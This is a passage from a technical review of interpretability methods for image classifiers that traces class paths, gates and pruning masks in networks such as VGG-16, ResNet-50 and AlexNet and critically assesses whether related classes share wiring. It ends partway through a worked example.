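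A union can only grow as more images are added. Suppose a connection appears in the paths of 1% of beagle photographs. The chance that it is in the class path after m photographs is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which is 10% after ten photographs, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. With enough photographs, a connection that matters for one beagle in a hundred counts as much as one that matters for all of them. One class can therefore have a larger path than another because it has more photographs, or more varied ones.

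*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the size of a class path begins to level off at around 100 images, and that adding more images does not make the path cover the whole network. Its paths consist of units instead of connections, and each position in a channel counts as a separate unit. The levelling off suggests that comparisons between classes with a few hundred images each are reasonably fair, though rare units will still be among the last added.

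Xie and colleagues correct for this growth. Because a merged path can be much larger than the path of one image, they keep only the units that appear in more than a share β of the paths, with β between 0.6 and 0.9. They also sort the images of a class into as many as seven groups with similar paths and merge each group separately, reasoning that a network may recognise yellow cats a little differently from brown ones. The resulting class path contains the units used by most images in a group, while the plain union contains those used by any image, so overlaps computed from the two would not be comparable.

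At θ = 0.5, Qiu and colleagues report these densities for three ImageNet classifiers:

| Network | Density | Chance Jaccard overlap of two paths this dense |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 20.5% | 0.11 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 0.09 |

The paths leave out about four-fifths of each network, but this doesn't show that a network could do without most of its connections, because a path leaves out every negative contribution and often a large part of the positive ones. In the worked example above, input A is enough on its own at θ = 0.5, although it supplies less than half of the positive contributions.

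A single density for a whole network also hides large differences between layers. In a convolutional layer, each weight is used at many positions, and each use counts as a separate connection. The three fully connected layers of VGG-16 therefore hold about 89% of its weights but less than 1% of its connections. A density computed over weights mostly reflects those three layers, while one computed over connections almost entirely reflects the layers before them. Qiu and colleagues also report density layer by layer, and they divide training into three phases according to how the paths develop. The layer-by-layer figures are more useful for judging overlap, since two paths that each take up much of a layer will share a good deal by chance.

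### How much the paths of different classes overlap

Qiu and colleagues compared class paths in LeNet, a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Two digits' paths overlapped by about 0.5 on average, but the digit 1 overlapped with the others by only about 0.35. They call such differences path specialisation, meaning that each class's wiring is partly its own.

An overlap of 0.5 is high for paths that are supposed to be specialised. If two digits have paths of 100 connections each, they share 67 of them, and each path has 33 of its own. Independent paths would overlap this much only if each contained two-thirds of the network. Unless LeNet's paths are that dense, much of the overlap comes from connections that are used for digits in general.

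The result for the digit 1 may have a simpler explanation than specialised wiring. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so it activates fewer units than an 8, and its path may be smaller, which would lower its Jaccard overlap with the others. If the path for 1 has 64 connections, the others have 100, and it shares two-thirds of its connections with each of them, as in the example above, then each pair shares about 43 of about 121 connections, an overlap of 0.35. A smaller path with no special relation to the others could produce the whole effect. Intersection over minimum would help distinguish the two explanations.

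Gan and colleagues give more detailed figures for unit paths, again at θ = 0.5. For ImageNet they picked ten classes at random.

| Network and classes | Average overlap | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ten ImageNet classes | 36.2% | 36.6% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes | 37.6% | 39.1% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 63.4% | 65.1% |

Gan and colleagues conclude that class paths are distinctive, which they need to detect adversarial images. The narrow range of the overlap figures is more informative about categories than their level. If animals shared one set of units and artefacts another, some pairs of classes would overlap much more than average. In AlexNet, nine out of ten pairs had an overlap no more than 0.4 percentage points above the average.

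The table puts a rough upper limit on how much more wiring two classes share when both are animals or both are artefacts. ImageNet's images are split almost evenly between animals and artefacts, so ten random classes might include five of each, giving 20 same-side pairs and 25 crossing pairs. The difference between the two groups is largest if the five highest overlaps all belong to same-side pairs, with those five at the maximum and the other fifteen at the 90th percentile. The same-side pairs would then average 37.0% in AlexNet and the crossing pairs 35.6%, a difference of about 1.4 points. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives about 3.5 points. The true differences are probably smaller. The actual ten classes may not have split evenly, but a split of six and four gives similar limits.

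This is strong evidence against a division of the whole network into an animal part and an artefact part, at least for units traced in this way. It is weaker evidence about the late layers, where category information tends to appear, because those layers contain few of the units. If each position in a feature map counts as a separate unit, the first layer of the original AlexNet contains about 44% of the network's units, and the two hidden fully connected layers contain about 1%. If animals and artefacts shared all the units in the early layers and none in the late ones, the figures for the whole network would hardly differ from those in the table. Measuring the overlap in each layer would settle whether the late layers are divided.

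Gan and colleagues found that the paths for any two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes overlapped by at most 0.44. This seems low, since the classes include 120 dog breeds, some of which even people confuse. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two paths for the same class would overlap. One could measure this by randomly splitting the beagle photographs in half and comparing the paths traced from each half. If those paths overlapped by 0.95, then even the most similar classes would use rather different units. If they overlapped by only 0.5, then paths for two breeds that overlapped by 0.44 would differ little more than two paths for the same breed.

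The overlap on CIFAR-10 is much higher, and Gan and colleagues attribute this to similarity between its classes, giving cats and dogs as an example. That explanation doesn't fit their figures very well. CIFAR-10 also contains airplanes, ships and trucks, so most of its pairs are no more alike than random pairs from ImageNet. If similarity caused the higher overlap, cats and dogs should overlap far more than other pairs, but no pair was more than four points above the average. A difference in path density would explain the figures more easily, because denser paths raise the overlap of every pair by a similar amount. The two sets of results also come from different networks, trained on images of different sizes.

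Qiu and colleagues tested the link with categories more directly on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five classes each. Among the 15 classes of three superclasses, paths overlapped more within a superclass than between superclasses. All the paths come from the same network, so a difference in density between networks can't explain this result. This directly supports the claim that related classes share more parts.

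The comparison is small, which limits the support it provides. It covers 15 classes from three of the 20 superclasses, which form 30 pairs within a superclass and 75 between superclasses. Superclasses that look very different, such as fish, flowers and furniture, would be easy to tell apart by shape and background alone, so several closely related animal groups would be a harder test. There are 126,126 ways to divide 15 classes into three groups of five, enough for a permutation test to establish whether the difference between the two sets of pairs is larger than chance would produce. However, that test could not show whether classes share wiring because they are the same kind of thing or because they look alike, and only lesions could show whether the superclasses have modules.

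Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, found the same tendency in vision transformers by intervening on the network. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and its MLP blocks (small fully connected networks that process each image patch separately), and whose edges carry information from each node to later ones. They pair each photograph with a copy in which an image generator has removed the object and filled in the background. One edge at a time, they replace the signal from the photograph with the signal from the copy. If this hardly reduces how much higher the network scores the correct class than the others, they remove the edge permanently. The remaining edges form a circuit, which the researchers check by measuring how accurately the network classifies images when only those edges carry information about the object.

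The circuits of related classes, such as two corgi breeds or a revolver and rifles, had a higher Jaccard overlap. Żukowska and colleagues choose edges by the effect of removing them, which makes it less likely that the CIFAR-100 result is an artefact of ranking contributions. However, a revolver and a rifle look alike and are also the same kind of thing, so these examples don't separate appearance from kind either. Żukowska and colleagues also found that the circuits for a single class differed from run to run, so some of the difference between the circuits of two classes is noise. The overlap between repeated runs for one class is therefore a more realistic upper limit than 1.

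### Whether the merged density counts categories

Qiu and colleagues also started with the path of one ImageNet class in ResNet-50, merged in the paths of more and more classes, and tracked the density of the union. It rose quickly up to about 50 classes and slowly after that. They relate this to ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories, which are at about the level of "dog" or "bird". The idea seems to be that once most of the basic categories are included, another class adds few new connections, because a second dog class mostly reuses the connections of the first.

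If the classes are merged in a random order, the curve can't be used as a quick way to detect shared parts or to count the groups of classes that share them. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why using only elementary counting.

Suppose that there are N classes and that a particular connection belongs to the paths of f of them. Choose n classes at random. The connection is missing from the union only if all n come from the N − f classes that don't use it. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n classes from N, and C(N − f, n) of those choices avoid the connection, so it is in the union with probability

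1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

Adding these probabilities over all connections gives the expected size of the union after n classes:

U(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − fₑ, n) / C(N, n)]

where fₑ is the number of classes that use connection e. The formula contains nothing about which classes these are. A connection that serves ten breeds of dog adds exactly as much to the expected curve as one that serves a dog, a teapot, a fire engine and seven other unrelated classes. If two networks have the same number of connections used by one class, by two classes and so on, they have the same expected curve, whatever their categories.

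Ecology and genomics use the same mathematics. *Round Goby (Neogobius melanostomus) impacts on benthic fish communities in two tributaries* calculates how many fish species to expect after visiting n sites. The formula is identical, with sites in place of classes and species in place of connections. *Panacus* presents a program that calculates how much distinct DNA a growing collection of genomes contains, using only a histogram of how many pieces of DNA occur in exactly one genome, in exactly two, and so on.

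A small example shows how much information is lost. Take 12 connections and four classes in two families, dogs (beagle and poodle) and vehicles (car and truck). In network A, six connections serve both dogs and the other six serve both vehicles. In network B, each of the six possible pairs of classes shares two connections that no other class uses. Each class belongs to three pairs, so it uses six connections, as in network A.

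| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of beagle and poodle | 1 | 0.2 |
| Overlap of beagle and car | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected union after one class | 6 | 6 |
| Expected union after two classes | 10 | 10 |
| Expected union after three classes | 12 | 12 |
| Expected union after four classes | 12 | 12 |

In network A, the second class belongs to the same family as the first in one case out of three, and the union stays at 6. In the other two cases it rises to 12, so the average is 10. In network B, any two classes share two connections, so the union is always 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. Every connection serves exactly two classes in both networks, so the formula gives 6, 10, 12 and 12 for one to four classes. The expected curve is the same for both networks, even though A has separate wiring for its two families and B's wiring does not distinguish them.

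A simple version of the explanation also fails to predict the bend at about 50 classes. Suppose ImageNet consisted of 100 basic categories with ten classes each, and each category had its own connections, used by all ten of its classes and no others. Merging classes in random order would keep adding new categories for a long time. After 50 classes, some of them from the same category, the union would contain only about 40% of its final connections.

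For comparison, imagine a network without any categories. It has 100 common connections, each with a 10% chance of belonging to any given class's path, and 100 rare ones, each with a 0.1% chance. These chances are independent, so no two classes are more closely related than any others. The table gives the expected size of the union of class paths as a share of its size after 1,000 classes.

| Classes merged | 100 separate categories | No categories |
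|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 64% |
| 100 | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | 89% | 72% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the network without categories, the union grows quickly up to about 50 classes and slowly afterwards, as Qiu and colleagues describe. By then it contains nearly all the common connections, and later classes add mostly rare ones. In the network with 100 categories, the union is still growing quickly at 100 classes. A bend at 50 is therefore no evidence that ResNet-50 has categories. It shows that some connections are used by many classes and others by few, which would be true of almost any network. The comparison doesn't prove that ResNet-50 lacks categories, because real categories overlap and vary greatly in size.

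The figure of 100 is also uncertain, because no level of the ImageNet tree marks the basic categories. The count depends on choices such as whether to divide birds into several categories and whether to separate sailing boats from motor boats. An estimate of 50 or 200 would be as easy to defend, so rough agreement with 100 is a weak test.

All of this assumes a random order, but Qiu and colleagues do not state the order in which they merged the classes, and the order matters a great deal. If they followed a list that places related classes next to each other, the early part of the curve might consist mostly of animals. With 100 separate categories, merging one complete category after another would make the curve climb in equal steps until the last category. Taking one class from each category before returning to any of them would make the curve rise in a straight line up to 100 classes and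 then stay flat, so neither order would produce a bend at 50.

Comparing an order that merges classes family by family with one that mixes families could reveal shared wiring that the average over random orders hides. In network A above, merging the two dogs before the two vehicles gives unions of 6, 6, 12 and 12, while alternating between the families gives 6, 12, 12 and 12. In network B, every order gives 6, 10, 12 and 12.

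In genomics, *HPRC2* plots how much new DNA a second group of genomes added to an earlier group. A single histogram was not enough for this, so the paper counts how often each piece of DNA occurs in each group separately. Similarly, for ImageNet, one could count how many dog breeds and how many other classes use each connection.

A researcher could run this comparison without tracing any new images, because the class paths from the follow-up paper can be downloaded from the Ptolemy-DL code repository, along with the program that extracts them. One could merge the paths of the 120 dog breeds and compare the size of the union with the sizes for many random sets of 120 classes. A much smaller union for the dogs would show that the breeds share unusually many units. Small class paths also produce a small union, so the random sets would need paths of about the same size as the dogs' paths. The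 comparison would also be worth repeating for each layer, and for groups that share a setting but are not the same kind of thing, such as sharks and scuba divers.

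## Paths found by learned gates in VGG-16, and the objection that pruning can invent paths

An effective path contains the connections that contributed most to a prediction. Another way to find a path is to turn down as much of the network as possible without changing the prediction. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) did this for single images, mainly in VGG-16, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They call the remaining channels a critical data routing path.

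### Training gates on a single image

Wang and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged and attach a gate to each channel of its convolutional layers. A gate is a number λ, never negative, that multiplies the channel's activations. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, a gate of 1 has no effect, and a larger gate amplifies the channel. All gates start at 1. The procedure then adjusts them for one image to make this quantity as small as possible:

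−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place. The first sum runs over the classes and is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second sum runs over the gates and is smallest when they are all 0. The constant γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05, sets how much a small path matters relative to a faithful one. The formula doesn't use the image's true label, so if the network mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, the procedure looks for the path that led to the mistake.

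The adjustment takes 30 steps. At each step, the penalty pushes every gate down equally hard, and a gate stays up only if lowering it would disturb the prediction. Among the steps that leave the network's top class unchanged, Wang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total and keep its gates. If no step leaves the top class unchanged, they reset every gate to 1, and the path is the whole network. Otherwise the path consists of the channels whose gates are above 0.

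The density of such a path depends partly on the settings. Under the usual momentum rule, with the published learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. After 20 steps, the gate of a completely useless channel would still be at about 0.4, so the channel would count as part of the path. A shorter run would therefore tend to produce denser paths in the same network.

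Wang and colleagues also report results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 in their *Supplementary Material*. The last two columns give the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Number of gates | Average density | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 4,000 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| AlexNet | 1,152 | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
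| ResNet-50 | 15,104 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

The gates do not change top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is the network's first guess, because the procedure requires the first guess to stay the same. The small loss in top-5 accuracy is more informative, since it shows that the path also preserves most of the network's other guesses.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the 2% of channels with the smallest activations, or the 2% with the smallest weights, and stopped as soon as the top prediction changed. Both procedures left about 89% of VGG-16. The learned gates reach a much lower density partly because they can amplify the remaining channels, by up to 10 times, to make up for the removed ones. The path therefore works as a circuit only with its channels rescaled, and the same channels at their original strength might produce a different prediction.

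The 13.5% is the share of channels kept for one image. It is not comparable with the 17.2% that Qiu and colleagues report for effective paths in VGG-16, which is the share of connections kept after merging the paths of all training images. If two neighbouring layers each keep 13.5% of their channels, about 1.8% of the connections between them join two kept channels.

To test whether the paths matter, Wang and colleagues switched off the channels with the largest gates in the original network. Switching off the top 1% of each path, which is five or six channels or 0.13% of the network, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, from about 71% to 37%. Switching off the whole path brought accuracy close to zero.

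This is strong evidence that the largest gates mark channels the network needs for that image. It doesn't show that those channels are specific to the image's class, because a few channels might be essential for nearly every image. One could test this by switching off the channels chosen for a beagle photograph while the network classifies trucks. Switching off five or six of the most active channels would also help show how much of the damage comes from losing any strong signal.

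### Clusters of classes, not superclasses

Wang and colleagues then asked whether images of the same class have similar gates. For each layer, they used two standard methods to cluster the images by their gates, and scored how well the clusters matched the classes. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains images of only one class, completeness is high if all images of a class fall into the same cluster, and the V-measure combines the two. All three scores tended to rise over VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, so the gates in later layers match the classes better.

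The absolute scores are harder to interpret because random clusters do not score zero. Randomly sorting 50,000 images, 50 from each class, into 1,000 equal clusters would give about 0.44 on all three measures. This is because a cluster of 50 images can contain at most 50 of the 1,000 classes, which counts as partial agreement. Wang and colleagues plot their scores on a scale from 0.4 to 0.8, so the lowest ones may be little better than chance.

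These scores test classes, not superclasses. A cluster that mixes beagles with one other class gets the same score whether that class is the basset hound or the fire engine. The rise with depth would look the same whether the network's paths followed the taxonomy or every class had an unrelated path. Averaging the gates of each class and comparing the distances between these averages with the distances between classes in WordNet would test the taxonomy directly.

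Within a class, gates also vary with the layout of the photograph. When Wang and colleagues clustered the paths of photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side and another showed squatting anglers holding their catch. Photographs of acoustic guitars separated into singers on a stage and guitars seen from the front. People compared clusterings of 100 classes and judged the gate-based clusters more consistent than clusters based on the activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer in 52% of cases, and less consistent in 22%. Two classes may therefore have similar paths simply because they appear in similar photographs.

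Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar pattern without training any gates. They traced each pixel's influence forward through a VGG-16 that classifies CIFAR-10 images. For six images of one category, the strongest routes coincided in some layers, while those of images from different categories did not. This study also compares single categories, not groups of related ones.

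### Detecting altered images

The main practical use of both gated paths and effective paths has been to detect adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier. The attacker may choose the wrong class in advance (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong class (an untargeted attack). Either way, the altered image looks almost the same as the original but the network classifies it differently, so the path through the network must change somewhere between the pixels and the output.

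Wang and colleagues found that the gates of an altered image resemble those of the original in the early layers, but become less like them and more like the gates typical of the target class in later layers. They trained standard classifiers on the gates of normal and altered images to tell the two apart. For the main experiment, they used one to ten training photographs per class, with one altered copy of each, and tested on one new photograph per class.

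Qiu and colleagues measure what share of an image's effective path also belongs to the path of its predicted class. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, this share is almost always 1 for normal images and mostly lower for altered ones. In larger networks, they compute it for each layer. They also trace a second path from the class with the second-highest score, because this is often the true class of an altered image. Their simplest detector subtracts a weighted sum of the second path's shares from a weighted sum of the first path's shares, and flags the image if the result is too low.

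Both groups report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Paths | Network | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | VGG-16 | Targeted | 0.88–0.92 |
| Gated | AlexNet | Targeted | 0.72–0.78 |
| Gated | ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.91–0.93 |
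| Effective | AlexNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.85–0.86 |
| Effective | ResNet-50 | Most untargeted attacks | 0.88–0.89 |
| Effective | AlexNet | One targeted attack | 0.94 |

One untargeted attack, which changes all the pixels over several rounds, was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.82. The rows for the two kinds of path come from different attacks, so they don't show which is better. When Qiu and colleagues ran both methods on the same attacks, effective paths usually did better, but the simple linear detector worked slightly better with gates on images with a conspicuous patch pasted on and images of random noise. Effective paths were also faster to extract, taking 1.4 seconds per image in AlexNet compared with 106 seconds for the gates. Detectors of this kind do worse against attackers who know how they work, as Gan and colleagues confirmed for their own version.

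The failures of these detectors are more relevant to categories than their successes. Wang and colleagues compared two altered photographs of a tabby cat, one that the network classified as a "car wheel" after an attack and one that it classified as a "tiger cat". The gates for the "car wheel" image clearly left the original path in the later layers. The gates for the "tiger cat" image showed a difference that was small or impossible to see, because the paths of the two kinds of cat overlap so much. Since most untargeted attacks end in a class close to the original, they limited their detection tests to targeted attacks.

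This is their best evidence that related classes share more parts, but it comes from a single pair of classes, which also look alike. The effective-path results fit the same pattern, since the targeted attack was easier to detect than its untargeted version. Qiu and colleagues instead explain that result by saying that reaching a chosen class takes a larger change to the image, though both explanations could be true.

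Successful detection doesn't require modules either. A detector only needs altered images to produce unusual combinations of active parts, and this can happen even if every class uses most of the same parts.

### Units that were silent on the original image

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues object that a network pruned for one image can keep its output by using units that were inactive for that image in the original network. They call these units dead, but "silent" is more accurate because the same units may be active for other images. A ReLU unit is silent when its inputs sum to zero or less. If pruning removes negative inputs, the unit can become active and contribute to the output in place of other units.

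A network with four hidden units is enough to show this. Units P and Q are in the first layer. In the second layer, S is P minus Q, with negative results set to zero, and T copies Q. The beagle score is 1.5 times S plus T.

| | Original network | Only P and S kept | Only Q and T kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| T | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beagle score | 3 | 3 | 3 |

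In the original network, Q suppresses S, and the whole score comes through Q and T. Keeping only P and S gives exactly the same score, because S becomes active once Q is removed. Both subnetworks contain half of the units and reproduce the score, so a pruning method could select either one, even though their Jaccard overlap is 0 and only Q and T produced the original score.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how far this can go in a real network. It repeatedly estimates how much each remaining unit affects the output and removes the active unit with the smallest effect. Because it removes only active units, silent units stay available to replace them. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until a tenth of the units remained. About 69% of the remaining units had been silent on the original image.

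That algorithm proves that the pruning objective allows invented paths, but not that sensible methods produce many of them. Wang's method did much better when its gates started at 1, and about 8% of the top tenth of its units had been silent in the original network. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths drifted much further from the originally active units. This is probably because gates of 1 reproduce the original network, so the search begins with the original activations. Random gates change the activations before the search begins, which may already make some silent units active.

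The 8% might also differ somewhat in Wang's experiments, because Khakzar and colleagues describe the method with a gate for each neuron, while Wang and colleagues use one for each channel. A neuron at a single position in a channel is often silent, but a whole channel is silent only if it is zero everywhere in the image.

Pruning can show that a subnetwork is sufficient for a task, but not that the full network relied on it. This makes the objection serious if the aim is to explain how the network recognised a particular beagle, because a path through P and S is then wrong. The objection matters less to an engineer who wants a small network that recognises beagles, and who might be satisfied with the path because it works.

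### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to choose units by their contribution to the response in the original network. Their simpler measure multiplies a unit's activation a by the gradient, which is the rate at which the response y changes when the activation changes slightly:

c = |a × ∂y/∂a|

A silent unit has an activation of 0, so its contribution is also 0. In the example above, Q and T each have an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, so each scores 3. P scores 0 because a small change in P leaves S silent. Keeping the two highest-scoring units therefore gives the path the network used.

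The formula approximates the effect of removing a unit, but in this example it works better than actually removing one. Switching off Q leaves the beagle score at 3 because S takes over, so a lesion would make Q look unimportant. Lesions of single units can miss important parts whenever the network has a substitute for them.

Their second measure averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. With either measure, they rank all the network's units together and keep the highest-ranked ones. Effective paths are also selected by contribution and never need an input with zero activation, so the silent-unit objection does not apply to them.

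To see what the different paths contain, Khakzar and colleagues kept only 2% of the units and generated an image that made them respond as strongly as possible. For a photograph of figs, paths chosen by contribution produced an image of figs. Most of the pruned paths produced something like noise, but those from gates that started at 1 did not. In a photograph of a bird, the top unit chosen by contribution in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye, and the top unit chosen by those gates responded to feathers. Judging such pictures is subjective, but they agree with the count of silent units. Wang's paths seem to be mostly real, with some invented parts.

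Selecting units by contribution also has a weakness, because an active unit can raise the output through some later units and lower it through others, leaving a net contribution close to zero. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measure the contribution of each chain of units from the input to the output. Their method guarantees that these contributions add up to the change in the output from a blank input. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they examined a unit that was active for images of 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for 3.

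The unit affects that score through 16,384 routes, one for each pair of units in the two layers above it. Many of these routes were strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled almost exactly. The positive and negative totals were about as large as when the same unit clearly affected another digit's score. Selecting units by net contribution would leave this unit out, even though it passes on strong signals. Liu and colleagues chose the unit because it was active but contributed little, so the example shows that cancellation happens but not how common it is.

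### What this means for measured overlap

Invented units in a path also distort its measured overlap with other paths. Suppose two beagle photographs really use the same units, and each extracted path has 100 units. If 8 units in each path are invented and none of these coincide, the paths share 92 units out of 108, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.85 instead of 1. If 69 are invented, they share 31 out of 169, and the overlap is 0.18. Invented units could also increase overlap, if the same few substitutes can produce a beagle score for many photographs. The error can go in either direction and may differ between pairs of classes.

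In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) give an idea of how much the choice of method matters. They used several methods to extract paths for individual ImageNet photographs, at the same average density, and measured how much the paths overlapped between photographs of the same class.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, single gradient | 18.7% | 15.0% |
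| Contribution, averaged gradient | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| Gates that start at 1 | 19.4% | 27.4% |
| Gates that start at random values | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 60.0% | 58.0% |

In VGG-11, changing only the starting values of the gates reduced the overlap from 27.4% to 7.3%. In AlexNet, the starting values made no difference. The high scores in the last row are partly a result of the method's design. Lin and colleagues train a second network to predict the path of each image, and they design it to use class information from the late layers when choosing units in the early ones. The second network may select units that are typical of the class even when the original network makes little use of them for a particular photograph.

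The exact percentages deserve little weight. Lin and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and trained and tested the classifiers on the same images. They also report an overlap of exactly 0 for randomly chosen units, although random paths normally share some units by chance. Their score is therefore probably not a plain Jaccard overlap, and only the differences between methods are useful. Those differences are so large that the same-class overlap from one method can't serve as the ceiling when another method is used to compare classes.

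A partial remedy for pruned paths is to record the original network's activations for each image, drop the units that were silent from its path, and measure the overlap again. If beagles and poodles still overlap more than beagles and trucks, invented units can't be the explanation. Repeating the extraction from several starting points would also show how much the path for a single image varies between runs. The same checks would be useful for circuits that researchers prune for a whole class, including those for AlexNet's 1,000 categories, but there a unit would be suspect only if it had been silent on nearly all images of the class.

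## Removing the weights that serve a single class

If a network uses some weights only to recognise dogs, removing them should not affect how well it recognises other classes. Csordás and colleagues use this idea to look for weights that serve a single class. They find the weights that are enough for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, remove the rest, and check how well the network still recognises the tenth class. This is a lesion test, so it tests for modules directly, but only for single classes and not for superclasses such as animals.

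### Training a keep-or-remove mask

The method starts with a trained network and leaves its weights frozen. Each weight gets a number l, which sets the probability p of keeping that weight:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

All the probabilities start at 0.9. At each training step, the procedure adds random noise to every l and keeps the weights for which the result is above zero, which happens with probability p. The other weights count as zero for that step. The network then classifies a batch of images, and the procedure adjusts the numbers l to reduce this quantity:

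classification error + α Σ l

The second term pushes every l down at the same rate. A weight survives only if removing it would increase the error enough to overcome that push. At the end, Csordás and colleagues keep every weight whose p is above 0.5. Most values of p finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little.

Each weight is either kept or removed, so a tiny change in l usually has no effect on the error, and ordinary training has no basis for adjusting l. Csordás and colleagues therefore classify the images using the actual choices, 0 or 1, but calculate the adjustments using a smooth approximation of them.

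If the constant α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and different tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too high, the mask loses weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raise α on the full task until accuracy starts to drop, then lower it until the network keeps, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy.

Unlike the gates of Wang and colleagues, these masks can't amplify the parts that remain. The silent-unit objection still applies, because a mask can remove negative weights. To check whether masking changes the computation, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early layers or only the late ones and left the rest intact. If the masked layers had begun to compute something new, they should have worked badly with the unmasked ones. But accuracy dropped only a little in almost every case, including a small CIFAR-10 classifier.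 Some substitute units may remain, but the masks probably don't create a wholly new network.

The masks are also fairly repeatable. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a network and a random pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The two masks had an average Jaccard overlap of 93%. Unrelated masks would overlap that much only if each kept more than 96% of the weights. But all the masks started from the same probabilities, so this doesn't show how much the result depends on the starting point.

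Csordás and colleagues mask weights instead of units because two classes can activate the same channel through different weights. For example, dogs might activate a channel through weights from fur detectors, and trucks through weights from wheel detectors. Masking units would count that channel as shared.

### Leaving out one class at a time

Csordás and colleagues tested a small network with four convolutional layers and an output layer. They trained it with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also tested ResNet-110, a much deeper network with an accuracy of about 93%.

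For each network, they first trained a reference mask on all ten classes. They then trained ten more masks, leaving out a different class each time. The weights exclusive to dogs, for example, are those that the reference mask keeps but the mask trained without dogs removes.

The table averages the published results over the ten classes. "Before" results use the reference mask, and "after" results use the mask trained without the class in question.

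| Network | Accuracy on the class before | Accuracy after | Range of losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, with dropout | 81% | 22% | 47–67 |
| Small network, without dropout | 78% | 40% | 28–47 |
| ResNet-110 | 92% | about 1% | 83–96 |

Accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. In ResNet-110, none of them lost more than about two percentage points, and some gained. Removing the weights exclusive to dogs from the small network with dropout raised its accuracy on cats by 11 points, because it stopped misclassifying cats as dogs.

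The small network lost 59 points on average when trained with dropout and 38 without it, so dropout seems to make a network rely more on exclusive weights. Lange's *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, using a different measure based on clusters of units.

These lesions are very selective. This holds for all ten classes, so differences in difficulty between classes can't explain it. In the slides for their conference talk, Csordás and colleagues conclude that classification depends heavily on features that classes do not share.

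### How much the last layer could explain

Each class has its own weights in the last layer, so a mask trained without dog images could remove all the weights leading to the dog output. Accuracy on dogs would then collapse even if the earlier layers had no weights used only for dogs.

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fix the last layer's mask to the reference mask, which was trained on all ten classes. The dog output therefore keeps its connections, so the loss of accuracy must come from weights removed in earlier layers.

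However, they don't report which layers contain those weights. Many could be in the layer before the output, which may act almost as an extension of it. In the small network, the last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with 1,152 incoming weights. If one of these channels mostly raises the dog score, all of its incoming weights could be exclusive to dogs. That layer also contains about 76% of the network's weights, so a total count of exclusive weights would be little evidence about the earlier layers. Fixing the mask of the last convolutional layer as well, then of the last two, would show how far the effect extends into the earlier layers.

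The control doesn't address a second problem. The mask is trained without dog images, but the network still has a dog output, which is always a wrong answer during this training. Lowering the dog score reduces the classification error, so training favours removing weights that raise that score, even if there is no penalty for keeping them. The procedure may therefore be training the network never to answer "dog" rather than finding the weights needed only for recognising dogs.

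The results fit this explanation well. A network that could not recognize dogs but had no bias against the answer "dog" would still classify about 10% of dog images correctly. ResNet-110 classified about 1% of images from the left-out class correctly, and it almost entirely stopped assigning that class to other images.

A small example shows how few connections this might take. Suppose channel A raises only the dog score, channel B raises the dog and cat scores equally, and channel C raises only the cat score. For one photograph of a dog, their activations are 2, 3 and 1.

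| | Dog score (A + B) | Cat score (B + C) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Dog |
| Without A | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Cat |

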